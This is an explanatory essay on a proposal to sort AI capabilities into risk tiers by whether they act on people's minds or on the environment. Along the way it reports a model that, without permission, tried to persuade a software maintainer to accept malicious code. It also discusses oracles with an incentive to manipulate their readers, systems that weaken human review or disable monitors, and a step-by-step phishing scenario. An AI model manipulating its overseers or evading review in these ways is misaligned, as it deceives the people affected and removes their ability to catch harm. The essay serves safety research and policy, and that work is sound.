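# Classifying AI capabilities by whether they act directly on human minds

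## What does it mean to sort AI capabilities by whether they act on minds?

Companies and governments that assess advanced AI systems apply extra testing or restrictions to the abilities they consider more dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. To do this for more than a handful of abilities, they need a way to sort them, and one candidate is by what each ability acts on. Some abilities, such as persuasion, flattery, emotional support and deceit, act on people directly through conversation. Others, such as engineering, programming and laboratory science, act on things and affect people only afterwards, if at all. The mind/environment axis is the proposal to sort AI capabilities into risk levels according to which of these two kinds they are.

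Persuading voters is one AI capability that acts on minds. Before the American, Canadian and Polish national elections of 2024 and 2025, researchers tested whether conversations with AI systems would change voters' minds. According to the summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), they did, with effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. The only result that matters in such a conversation is a change in what one person thinks, and perhaps in how that person will vote.

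Coding agents are AI systems that carry out programming work over many steps with little human oversight. One of them, Google's Big Sleep, helps security researchers find previously unknown flaws in software. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Such a flaw exists regardless of what anyone believes, and finding it leads to a repair or a break-in, either of which happens in the code first. People may later lose money or medical records, but the agent doesn't have to speak to them for that to happen.

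A mind-directed capability is intended to change what a person believes, feels, wants or does by communicating with that person. An environment-directed capability is intended to change software, machines, materials or organisms, whether or not the change later affects people.

Definitions of persuasion and deception often rest on intention and belief, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on both, warns that these concepts do not carry over easily to language models. The workable reading of "intended" is that the intention belongs to the people who build, deploy or instruct the system. If a system pursues an aim that nobody set, the relevant aim is whichever one best explains its behaviour. This reading leaves some borderline cases unclear, but it is enough to classify the voter's chatbot and the coding agent.

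### Capabilities, tiers and thresholds

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a capability as a task or function that a system can perform, together with how competently it performs it in specific conditions. For example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters at changing people's views in conversation. But after coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and human-length messages. Being more persuasive than an expert is therefore a capability of a system that is allowed to write quickly and at length.

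A risk tier is a class of capabilities that receives the same level of testing, safeguards or restriction. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Developers set their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level. These policies typically take an if-then form. For example, if a model can give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards before release. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most risk management of this kind is still voluntary.

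A threshold marks a level of one ability, while a tier groups different abilities together. The mind/environment axis is a proposed way to group them. A developer who adopted it would put persuasion and companionship in one class and hacking and laboratory science in another, before measuring how good any model was at them. The axis does not determine which class should be treated more strictly. The version that has drawn interest gives mind-directed capabilities their own tier, and that choice needs a separate argument.

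The axis has no canonical statement, and no existing framework rests on it, but it does have antecedents. The nearest is probably the "Human Influence" risk domain in *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The agenda defines this domain by what AI does to people: manipulating, persuading, deceiving or imperceptibly influencing them. But Human Influence is one of six domains, ranked equally with Cyber Misuse and Dual-use Science, and the agenda does not group the other five into an opposing class. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) also comes close to the axis, pairing the usual question of what models can do with the question of what AI can get people to do.

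Other lists are organised differently. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how they arise, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put influence and manipulation with cyberattacks under malicious use, and risks to human autonomy with labour-market effects under systemic risks. Influence and manipulation are therefore in a separate chapter from human autonomy, though sorting by direct action on minds would probably group them together. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts persuasion and manipulation, deception, cyberattacks, weapons and four other categories in one flat list.

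### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and companionship

The mind-directed side of the axis includes many capabilities, and writers use the same words for them in different senses. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) offers the most usable definitions. Its broadest term is influence, which includes coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through irresistible incentives, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist.

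Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no falsehood, since a speaker can play on someone's guilt or fear while saying only true things. When El-Sayed and colleagues apply these definitions to AI, they avoid the problem of intention by counting an output as persuasive if its manner is likely to convince users, regardless of what anyone intended.

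The paper concedes that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Its example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. A chatbot can likewise combine persuasion and manipulation in a single conversation.

The mind/environment axis also groups harmless and harmful influence together. Rational persuasion and manipulation are both mind-directed, so a tutor who explains a proof and a swindler who invents a dead relative fall on the same side. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage to a person's autonomy from having their judgement bypassed, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. On their view, manipulation always carries some process harm, while rational persuasion carries none but can still lead to outcome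 harm. For example, someone might follow excellent advice about nutrition and serve a child a meal without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Some writers define persuasion more narrowly or more broadly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits "persuasion" to giving reasons and treats manipulation as separate. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, extends it to building relationships, hijacking attention and even inventing new ideologies. The middle definition, which covers both rational and manipulative influence, has a practical advantage because most experiments measure whether people changed their minds, not which kind of influence changed them.

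The AI Security Institute divides the field for a different purpose, testing. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, splits influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. Deception means deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Persuasion means directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions. Relationship-seeking means producing outputs that encourage the user to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring the user's emotions. Deception is therefore a separate category from persuasion, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a form of persuasion. The institute's categories follow its experiments, so this disagreement matters less than it may seem. The institute studied deception with 16,000 people playing games in which they had reason to keep information from an AI.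 It studied persuasion by testing 19 models on more than 700 political issues, with over 76,000 participants. Gausen adds that the three abilities often occur together, as when a system uses its rapport with someone to persuade them more effectively.

Relationship-seeking is the item on that list least like the ordinary idea of persuasion, since the system need not argue for anything. It still counts as mind-directed because it is intended to produce a feeling. An AI companion is a system that people design or use for friendship, romance or emotional support over repeated conversations, so a general-purpose assistant becomes a companion to anyone who uses it as one. El-Sayed and colleagues list features that build trust and rapport, including politeness, mimicry, praise, statements of empathy, and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of what is true). Such rapport makes people more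 receptive to good arguments but also easier to manipulate.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whom it reaches

People discussing dangerous capabilities often conflate capability, propensity and exposure. Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it to the task. Propensity is what it tends to do without being pushed. Exposure is how many people it reaches, and for how long. A model could be very good at manipulation but almost never attempt it, or be bad at it but attempt it constantly with millions of users.

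*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, shows how much the first two can differ. It reports nine studies of the Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their view of a question about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards that leaned towards one side. Afterwards everyone rated their view again and faced choices about acting on it, including one that involved money. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they instead told it not to deceive or invent facts.

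This design yields two measurements. The number of manipulative cues in the model's messages measures its propensity to manipulate under each set of instructions. The change in participants' beliefs and behaviour, relative to the control group, measures what Akbulut and colleagues call efficacy, which is the closer of the two to capability. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict efficacy, so counting them would be a poor guide to how much people's minds had changed. But a developer who measured only that change could miss a model that manipulates frequently but ineffectively.

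Exposure is a separate factor, and for mind-directed capabilities it has two parts, the number of people and the length of contact. Gausen reports that in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 3,500 people talked with models over a month, and the researchers varied how strongly each model sought a relationship and how much contact each person had with it.

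Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group had a chatbot that, over eight weeks, covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, those figures correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. (Persuasion researchers more often use percentage points for the gap between treated and control groups on a 0–100 scale of agreement.) Kalla argues that chatbots cannot force anyone to sit through an overt attempt at persuasion, so experiments that assign people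 to one probably overstate the danger. The two treatments differ in technique as well as dose, so the gap does not isolate exposure, but it does show that an effect measured in a compulsory conversation is a poor guide to ordinary use.

This matters for tiers because a larger capability need not do more harm, since the total also depends on how many people it reaches. As a rough illustration with invented audiences, a stealth campaign with a 1-point effect might reach ten million users, while an open conversation with a 21-point effect might reach only the 10,000 people who agreed to have it. If the effect were the same for everyone, the campaign would change about 100,000 answers and the conversation 2,100. The coding agent's skill at finding flaws is likewise separate from its tendency to act on them unasked and from the number of systems within its reach.

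### Four tests for a tiering axis

A distinction can be real and still be a bad way to organise safety rules. A safety framework should use the mind/environment axis, or any alternative to it, only if it passes four tests.

1. Different people can sort cases consistently. Two evaluators who look at the same capability should put it in the same tier without conferring. The voter's chatbot and the coding agent are easy. It is harder to place what the AI Security Institute saw in its own testing in summer 2026, when a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried, without permission, to persuade the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code.

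2. The tiers track severity of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a stricter tier ought to hold the capabilities that can do more damage. A few exceptions would be tolerable. If much of the worst damage came from the lower tier, the ranking would be steering attention and money to the wrong place.

3. Evaluators can measure where a model stands. A threshold is no use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. This is a live worry on the mind-directed side: Linch judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Gausen gives a reason. Influence depends on who the user is, how long the interaction lasts and where it takes place, so a test that looks only at the model's answers misses the effect on the person. Randomised trials with human participants capture that effect,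 but they take far more effort than an automated benchmark.

4. Each tier calls for different safeguards. If a developer would test, monitor and restrict both kinds of capability in the same way, two tiers are just two names for one policy. Some safeguards do look specific to one side. Sandboxing, which cuts a system off from the internet or from certain files, limits what a coding agent can break. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest checking a model's text for manipulation, which would do nothing about a flaw in a web server. To pass, the axis needs differences like these to hold across most of each tier, and not only for the examples that come to mind first.

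## Why might acting on minds deserve its own risk tier?

The case for a separate tier has to be pieced together from work with other aims, such as designing safer AI systems or forecasting propaganda. The most developed part concerns the information a system has about people, which is not quite the same as its effect on them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged AI safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work without human models, by which they mean anything a system has learned about how people think or what they approve of. Their example is a program that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

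### Checking a system that knows what people approve of

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers who have built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, and want it to design the mass transit network for a new city. The engineers aren't sure the system is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox on data about a made-up city, and then on stranger made-up data to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. Its designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The engineers must then decide whether to build one.

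For Kumar and Garrabrant, much depends on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, the fact that a design looks good to the engineers is decent evidence that it is good. If it does, there is a second possible explanation, which is that the system has fitted the design to the engineers' tastes. They can't easily rule this out, because their own judgement is the only instrument they have. The argument is roughly this:

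1. People check the system's work by judging whether it looks good to them.
2. A system that models people has information about what looks good to them, and not only about what is good.
3. A bad design that looks good is sometimes easier to produce than a good design.
4. So people's approval is weaker evidence of quality when the system models people.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose that half the designs are good, and that the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the designs they approve are good. Now suppose the system has learned their tastes, so that they approve 60% of its bad designs. The share of approved designs that are good falls to 60%, even though the engineers are just as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.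 The student's score goes up, but the teacher learns less from it about what the student knows.

Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. When engineers spot a flawed design, they reject it and fix the system. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system, not every time the system searches for a design.

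Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has two replies. He thinks the loss of independence matters far less than whether the developers chose a good training scheme in the first place. He also argues that a useful audit already requires the system to know something about human preferences. The audit tests whether a design is what people want, and a system that knew nothing about what people want would be unlikely to produce such a design. A transit planner, for instance, has to know that passengers dislike long walks between platforms. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this, since they use the same transit example to show how hard it is to keep knowledge of people out of a task. Their argument therefore works best as a claim about degree, that checkers' approval is weaker evidence the more a system knows about them.

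The argument also doesn't fully match the distinction between mind-directed and environment-directed capabilities. Designing a transit network is environment-directed, because the network is made of rails and tunnels, yet this is the case that worries Kumar and Garrabrant. Their argument is a reason to be careful with any system that knows a lot about people. That includes systems with mind-directed capabilities almost by definition, because it is hard to persuade or comfort someone without some ability to predict how they will respond. But it may also include a coding agent that has learned from human writing. Whether developers can in practice leave people out of training is a separate question.

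### Telling prediction from manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main claim is that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space is the range of systems engineers might build, with similar systems close together. Engineers often end up with something slightly different from what they intended, so they should want similar designs to be safe too. A system that accurately predicts how people will react to a statement is a small change away from one that picks its statements to get a reaction. The same knowledge would help a system hide its activity, or break into a secure network by anticipating the mistakes of the people who run it.

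Their toy example of a bug is a flipped sign, which makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective. The result is probably useless if the objective was to solve puzzles, but it could be horrific if the objective was to satisfy human preferences. Shah accepts the point about manipulation but not the one about the flipped sign. He thinks the flipped-sign argument assumes that developers will build a powerful optimiser, give it a goal and then have no way to correct that goal.

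In a 2021 discussion with Shah, Garrabrant said that the original essay had left out what he now considered the strongest reason, which was that overseers who looked inside a system couldn't tell whether it was predicting people or manipulating them. This worried him more than his earlier main concern, that a system might slip from prediction into manipulation. A doctor who explains a treatment clearly and a doctor who steers a patient into it both rely on a good sense of how the patient will react, so an observer who could see only that they were thinking about the patient would learn very little about which doctor was explaining and which was steering.

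This led him to a different way of drawing the boundary. Developers don't need a line that separates all the good reasoning from all the bad. They need one that keeps all the bad reasoning out and still leaves enough good reasoning inside to be useful. A system that thought only about transistors, scanning technology or quantum computers might meet that standard, because an overseer who caught it thinking about people at all would know that something had gone wrong. As premises and a conclusion:

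1. Overseers can't reliably separate safe reasoning about people from dangerous reasoning about people.
2. They have a better chance of separating reasoning about people from reasoning about physical subjects.
3. Reasoning about physical subjects alone could be enough to do something very valuable.
4. So it is worth trying to build systems that stay within those subjects.

Garrabrant didn't claim much confidence in the third premise. He saw a moderate probability that systems of this kind would be significantly easier to make safe, and only a small but non-negligible probability that they could get the world through the dangers of advanced AI.

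This argument explains better than the others why a tier would put honest persuasion together with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues found the line between the two hard to sustain in practice. On Garrabrant's reasoning, that is a good reason for a category that covers both, since a safety boundary should run where the people enforcing it can see it. A serious drawback is that the tier would also include tutors, medical advisers and most other assistants. It might even have to extend beyond human minds, because Garrabrant and Shah agreed that a developer who took this route should probably exclude reasoning about agents in general.

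Shah prefers to think of a spectrum, with problems where an automated process gives the system all its feedback at one end and sales and marketing at the other. He thinks a system's position depends mostly on its task and less on where the feedback comes from. A system that learns to make better transistors will mainly learn about transistors, even if a person grades its work. Although he is the sceptic in this exchange, he supports steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, so he endorses a loose version of the axis as a guide to what people should use AI for.

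The remaining disagreement is about oversight. If people grade how a system reasons, and not only its results, their grades give it a lot of information about people. Shah came to accept this during the discussion. He guessed, with a number he said he had made up, that such grading might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, while adding perhaps 1% to what a sales system already had. He still thought close human oversight was far more likely to work than keeping people out. He also thought the protection from keeping people out would weaken as systems improved, since an extremely capable physics system with goals of its own would have reason to learn about the people around it, and could do so quickly.

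### Systems that can only answer questions

An older line of research studies oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that oracles are appealing because they affect the world only through their answers and because designers can build them without long-term goals. But those answers still change the world, because people read them and act on them.

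Suppose designers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts, and someone asks it whether a bank will fail this month. If it says yes and depositors believe it, they may withdraw their money and bring the bank down, which would make the forecast true and earn the oracle its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives* analyses such self-fulfilling prophecies with diagrams that trace what a system's decision affects and what affects its reward. Here the answer affects the readers, the readers affect the world, and the state of the world determines the reward, so the oracle has both an incentive to influence events and the ability to do so.

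One proposed fix, the counterfactual oracle, gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads. The designers withhold randomly chosen answers from readers and score them against what actually happens. People read the rest, which earn no reward. So when influencing events could increase its reward, the oracle has no readers through whom to influence them.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, expected most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers, to gain more control over the world. They offered two designs to prevent this: the counterfactual oracle and a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of possible answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses resetting an oracle after every question, so that it can't manipulate the same user over a long period, and considers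 oracles that deal only with mathematics. According to the paper, even a mathematical oracle poses some risk, because a larger AI system might exploit the oracle's flaws to manipulate its user.

The oracle argument for a separate tier is short:

1. Developers can cut off a system's direct access to networks, machines and materials.
2. They can't cut off its effect on the people who read its answers without making it useless.
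3. So influence on people is the route that remains after developers have closed the others.

Researchers are still proposing oracles. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a prominent example, the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues, which would form theories to explain data and answer questions about them without acting as an agent. The paper questions whether anyone could keep such a system isolated, and repeats an earlier warning that isolation offers little safety if the system's aims conflict with its users'.

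The conclusion is true but covers more than persuasion. Suppose a chemist asks an oracle how to make a nerve agent and gets a correct answer. The answer passes through the chemist's mind, but the oracle hasn't persuaded the chemist of anything, and the danger comes from the chemistry. An oracle's text can contain a recipe as easily as a manipulative appeal. The argument establishes the important point that sandboxing isn't enough to make a system safe, but it gives no reason to rank persuasion as riskier than recipes.

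At least one writer has explicitly sorted AI risks by how a system acts. *AI Safety – Analyse Affordances*, a forum post that grew out of a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, groups them by affordances, the actions available to a system. It lists coding, tool use and "maybe human persuasion" as the main affordances of current language models, and calls this division a starting point, not a correct or complete taxonomy. It covers only fairly direct harms and leaves out unemployment and conflict between nations, where the link to any particular action of an AI system is much less clear.

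For coding, the post suggests sandboxes, labels on AI-written code and training that makes a model forget the languages used to control a computer. For tool use, it suggests monitoring, logs and human approval of critical actions. For persuasion, it lists several ways things could go wrong, including threats, bribes and ideas that spread like viruses, but no safeguards, and the author admits to finding it hard to say anything concrete. One test of the axis is whether each tier calls for different safeguards, and this difference mildly supports it. The support would be stronger if anyone knew which safeguards persuasion needs.

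The routes are also connected in a way the post doesn't mention. Human approval is a safeguard against the misuse of tools, and it fails if the system can persuade the approver. In a small example from the AI Security Institute, a model tried to persuade a software maintainer, whose review protected the project's users, to accept malicious code. A system that is good at hacking might also weaken safeguards by disabling the software that monitors it. But developers usually rely on human review when their software safeguards fail, so an ability that weakens human review also weakens the protection against many other abilities.

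### Could persuasion become powerful early?

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gives a different reason to watch persuasion separately: it might become powerful before AI systems can carry out long-term plans of their own. Persuasion is easy to practise because a conversation takes minutes and a developer can ask the person afterwards what they now believe. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for about 30 million ten-minute chats with a model. By contrast, running a company for a year yields only one ambiguous lesson. There is also a large market for persuasion, with companies spending roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020.

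To make the forecast more precise, Barnes described three systems that would each have to succeed with about half of their users.

- Highly competent persuasion: people know that the AI may be lying to them, talk to it for as long as they like, and come away trusting it more than their other sources of information.
- A companion bot: after some months people have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.
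- An assistant bot: it is so reliable on everyday matters that people turn to it on questions they can't check, and let it filter much of what they read.

Barnes estimated the chance that each of the three systems would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, given about $100 million of dedicated effort. The estimates were 15%, 30% and 30%, and Barnes called them "very made-up". The first is lower partly because people have always tried to manipulate one another, so natural selection should have left few easy ways for a stranger to do it. The other two systems don't need an easy way, because they work by spending time with people. Barnes thought the main bottleneck on human persuasion was personal attention, which an AI system can give to millions of people at once.

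Barnes was most concerned that persuasive AI would change how ideologies compete. Movements that want to spread now have trouble keeping their members and passing their beliefs intact to their members' children. Persuasive AI could make both much easier, and the movements that spread most aggressively would gain the most. People might then let their families see only material from their own side, for fear of what a rival's AI would do to them. At the extreme, Barnes imagined stable authoritarian states or sealed-off ideological communities that could no longer cooperate, including on managing dangerous technologies.

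Barnes nevertheless judged this threat perhaps ten times smaller than the more standard one, in which developers fail to align a powerful AI system with human interests and it seizes control. The two overlap, and Barnes suggested that about a quarter of the scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion on a societal scale. This supports paying separate attention to persuasion but hardly justifies putting it in the strictest tier, and Barnes was unsure whether to treat it as a threat in its own right.

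### Persuasion and the correction of other mistakes

The most recent statement of the case is *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch ranks persuasion among the most important capabilities to worry about, and complains that people in AI safety mostly treat it as one thing among many to track. Linch expects persuasion to be a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover, but also worries about harms that don't depend on one. Persuasion could lead people to believe false things, which would make them worse at handling the arrival of superhuman AI, or it could entrench preferences that they would have abandoned after better reflection.

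Spelled out, this second part depends on a claim about how people fix mistakes:

1. People will have to make difficult decisions about advanced AI and will get some of them wrong.
2. To put those mistakes right, they need reasonably accurate beliefs and the ability to reconsider what they want.
3. Very persuasive AI could damage both.
4. So it could do harm of its own and also make other harms harder to notice and correct.

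If the argument works, mind-directed capabilities have a special status regardless of how many people each one hurts directly. When an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, the staff know within minutes and can start restoring the systems. Someone who has come to trust the wrong adviser gets no such signal, and may ask that same adviser whether anything is wrong. *AI for epistemics*, also from Forethought, similarly argues that how well a society understands what is happening could determine whether it chooses its future wisely or stumbles into a catastrophe.

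The second premise seems right, but the conclusion doesn't apply only to mind-directed capabilities. A hidden flaw in widely used software can also go unnoticed for years, and even a society with excellent judgement can't undo some physical harms, such as deaths in an epidemic. A strict tier for everything that changes minds would also hold back some of the best remedies for the harm Linch describes. *AI for epistemics* expects AI tools to help people reason better, and tools that do this by talking to people are mind-directed too.

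The argument from timing has also weakened. Tadepalli quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who predicted in October 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. Linch wrote most of the essay before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its November 2026 report on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In a note added afterwards, Linch considers it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans further towards seeing a pause in AI development as the greater priority. Persuasion would be just as harmful, but if automated research comes first, many dangerous abilities may improve at about the same time, and there is less reason to prepare for persuasion first.

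### How much can a system achieve with words?

These arguments all assume that a sufficiently intelligent system could change minds to a degree that matters. Sceptics doubt that intelligence alone would let a system achieve much by sending text. A chess program much stronger than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it starts with half its pieces, and an AI system that can only send messages may be similarly limited. It could surely convince someone in five minutes that a sum is correct, but it is much less clear that any series of messages would convince the same person to commit murder.

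Sceptics argue partly that human persuasion relies on more than words. An employer can offer a salary, and a friend will be hurt if the answer is no, whereas people know that a chatbot is a program, and they can close the laptop. Even history's great persuaders may owe much of their reputation to circumstance. Rasputin had enormous influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, but they were isolated and desperate for someone to heal their son, and other people at court recognised his influence and killed him.

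This case is fairly convincing against the idea that AI could make anyone do anything, but it leaves room for considerable persuasive power short of that. A sceptic can accept that a system might match the most charismatic leaders in history and tailor its message to many individuals at once. Linch's argument requires no more than this, and asks readers to picture something better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not a hypnosis machine. Text also carries enough information for ordinary persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when AI systems out-persuaded human experts.

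Two further replies question the objection's view of persuasion. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, thinks that most persuasion works by showing people that something is in their interest, which is easiest when it really is. He compares a persuader to a financial market maker, who profits by arranging trades that leave both sides better off. An AI system could become extremely good at finding actions that benefit both the user and whoever controls the system, and then present true evidence for them. Binder treats this as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, and expects even that bound to be well above human level for sufficiently intelligent models. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* reaches a similar view from the user's side. It argues that people should imagine an adviser who is nearly always right, rather than the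 salesman they tend to picture. Trusting such an adviser would be in the user's interest, but the user might not notice the rare piece of bad advice.

If these replies are right, the danger comes more from long reliance on a useful system than from any one conversation, and some of the obvious safeguards would miss it. Restricting an oracle to a few possible answers does nothing about an assistant that people consult all day. A filter for lies or emotional pressure would flag little from Binder's persuader, whose statements are all true. Evaluators would have to examine which true statements the system selected and who gained when people acted on them.

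## Where does the line between minds and the environment fall?

A tiering axis should first of all lead two evaluators, working separately, to put the same capability in the same tier. They would agree on the voter's chatbot and the coding agent, but many of the abilities that worry developers act on a person at some points and on a machine at others. One example is phishing, a fraud in which the attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get a password or access to a computer.

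### One phishing attack, step by step

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to get into the network of a small manufacturer. The agent first reads the company's website and the staff's public profiles, and learns that a clerk in accounts pays a certain supplier at the end of each month. This research hasn't yet changed anything in a person's mind or in a machine, so strictly it is neither mind-directed nor environment-directed. But the agent now has the sort of information about people that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out of AI systems.

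Next the agent writes an email that seems to come from the supplier, with an invoice attached. The text is mind-directed because it is meant to make the clerk believe something. The agent also registers a web address one letter away from the supplier's real one. This changes a computer record, but its only use is to make the lie more believable.

Then the agent has to win the clerk's trust. The clerk writes back to ask why the invoice is early, and the agent replies with a plausible excuse and a friendly remark about the coming holiday. This is the most clearly mind-directed part of the attack, and it ends when the clerk opens the attachment. Malicious code then runs on the clerk's computer and gives the criminal access to it. The code would run the same way if the clerk had opened the file by accident, so this step is environment-directed.

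Evaluators could probably agree on how to classify most of these steps, but not phishing as a whole. Suppose that 5% of the people who get such an email open the attachment, and that the code works on 40% of their computers. Then 2% of the emails lead to a break-in. An AI system that doubled either figure would raise this to 4%, so evaluators can't use the amount of harm to decide which kind of capability phishing is. The steps can also replace each other. A criminal who knows of a serious enough flaw in the company's software doesn't need to deceive the clerk, and hardly any code is needed if the clerk can be talked into reading out a password.

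Security specialists tend to count all of this as hacking. Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute (AISI) as calling social engineering (tricking people into granting access) "a recognised component of cyber tradecraft". AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a real mixed case, in which a model tried to persuade a software maintainer during a cybersecurity task.

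A developer with two tiers could put phishing as a whole in the stricter one, or could test and restrict each step separately. Separate treatment fits the classification better, because people can classify the individual steps. But a thorough test of hacking then has to include a test of persuasion, because testing a model only against machines would miss attacks that rely on deceiving an employee.

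### Six hard cases

Some systems are harder to divide into steps. A recommendation algorithm, for instance, chooses which video a person sees next. Its engineers usually want people to watch for longer, which is a change in what people do. But a mind-directed capability must also work by communicating with the person, and the algorithm only arranges what other people have made. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether that is communication. It seems better to count it, because choosing what someone sees can shape their beliefs as much as writing to them can. The drawback is that search engines and perhaps even spam filters could then count as mind-directed too.

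A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video of a person. Someone might ask an AI system for a video of a politician taking a bribe, then post it. The system has communicated only with the person who requested the video, who knows it is fake. An evaluator who looked only at this exchange would see nobody deceived, so the axis must also count communication through a go-between. Even with that rule, the axis describes some deepfakes badly, because the harm they do doesn't depend on changing what anyone believes. A fake sexual image can humiliate the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake.

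Laboratory instruction is the most important case. Suppose an untrained person asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus, and over several weeks the model explains the procedure, answers questions and works out why the cultures keep dying. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is mind-directed because the model's words add to a person's knowledge. But the harm would be an epidemic, and laboratory science is supposed to be one of the clearest environment-directed capabilities. If evaluators applied the definition literally, most help with weapons would count as mind-directed, as would help with cooking and car repair, and only systems that act with their own tools would count as environment-directed.

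Classifying a capability by the final effect the user wants, which here is a virus, would put nearly all persuasion on the environment side of the line, because persuaders nearly always want something to happen outside the other person's head. A swindler wants a bank transfer and a phisher wants access to a network, both of which are changes in computers. Even a political campaign wants marks on ballot papers.

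A more promising rule classifies an output by what must happen for it to succeed. A swindler's story succeeds if the victim believes it, even if it is false. Instructions for growing a virus succeed only if the virus grows, and a wrong temperature will ruin the culture however much the novice trusts the model. Under this rule, the phishing email is mind-directed, while the malicious code and the laboratory instructions are environment-directed. The rule also fits the intuition that the novice already wanted the virus and the model supplied only the means. If the model had persuaded a reluctant student to make one, that would have been a separate, mind-directed act.

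A model could be more dangerous than a textbook in a novice's hands partly because of its skill as a teacher. It can notice what the novice has misunderstood, or offer encouragement after a failed attempt. A developer who tested only the model's knowledge of biology could therefore underestimate the danger. The harm is physical but the model contributes to it by teaching, so an evaluator who has to choose one tier will overlook an important part of the case.

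A coding assistant that flatters its user is easier to divide into parts, because the code goes to a machine and the compliments go to the programmer, who may feel confident enough to skip a review and let a flaw through. But probably nobody intended the flattery. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a developer who trains a model on those ratings rewards it for being agreeable. Evaluators therefore have to rely on the aim that best explains the system's behaviour, and they may disagree about what that is. The case also shows that tiers have to apply to abilities rather than products, because almost any product with a chat window has some mind-directed ability.

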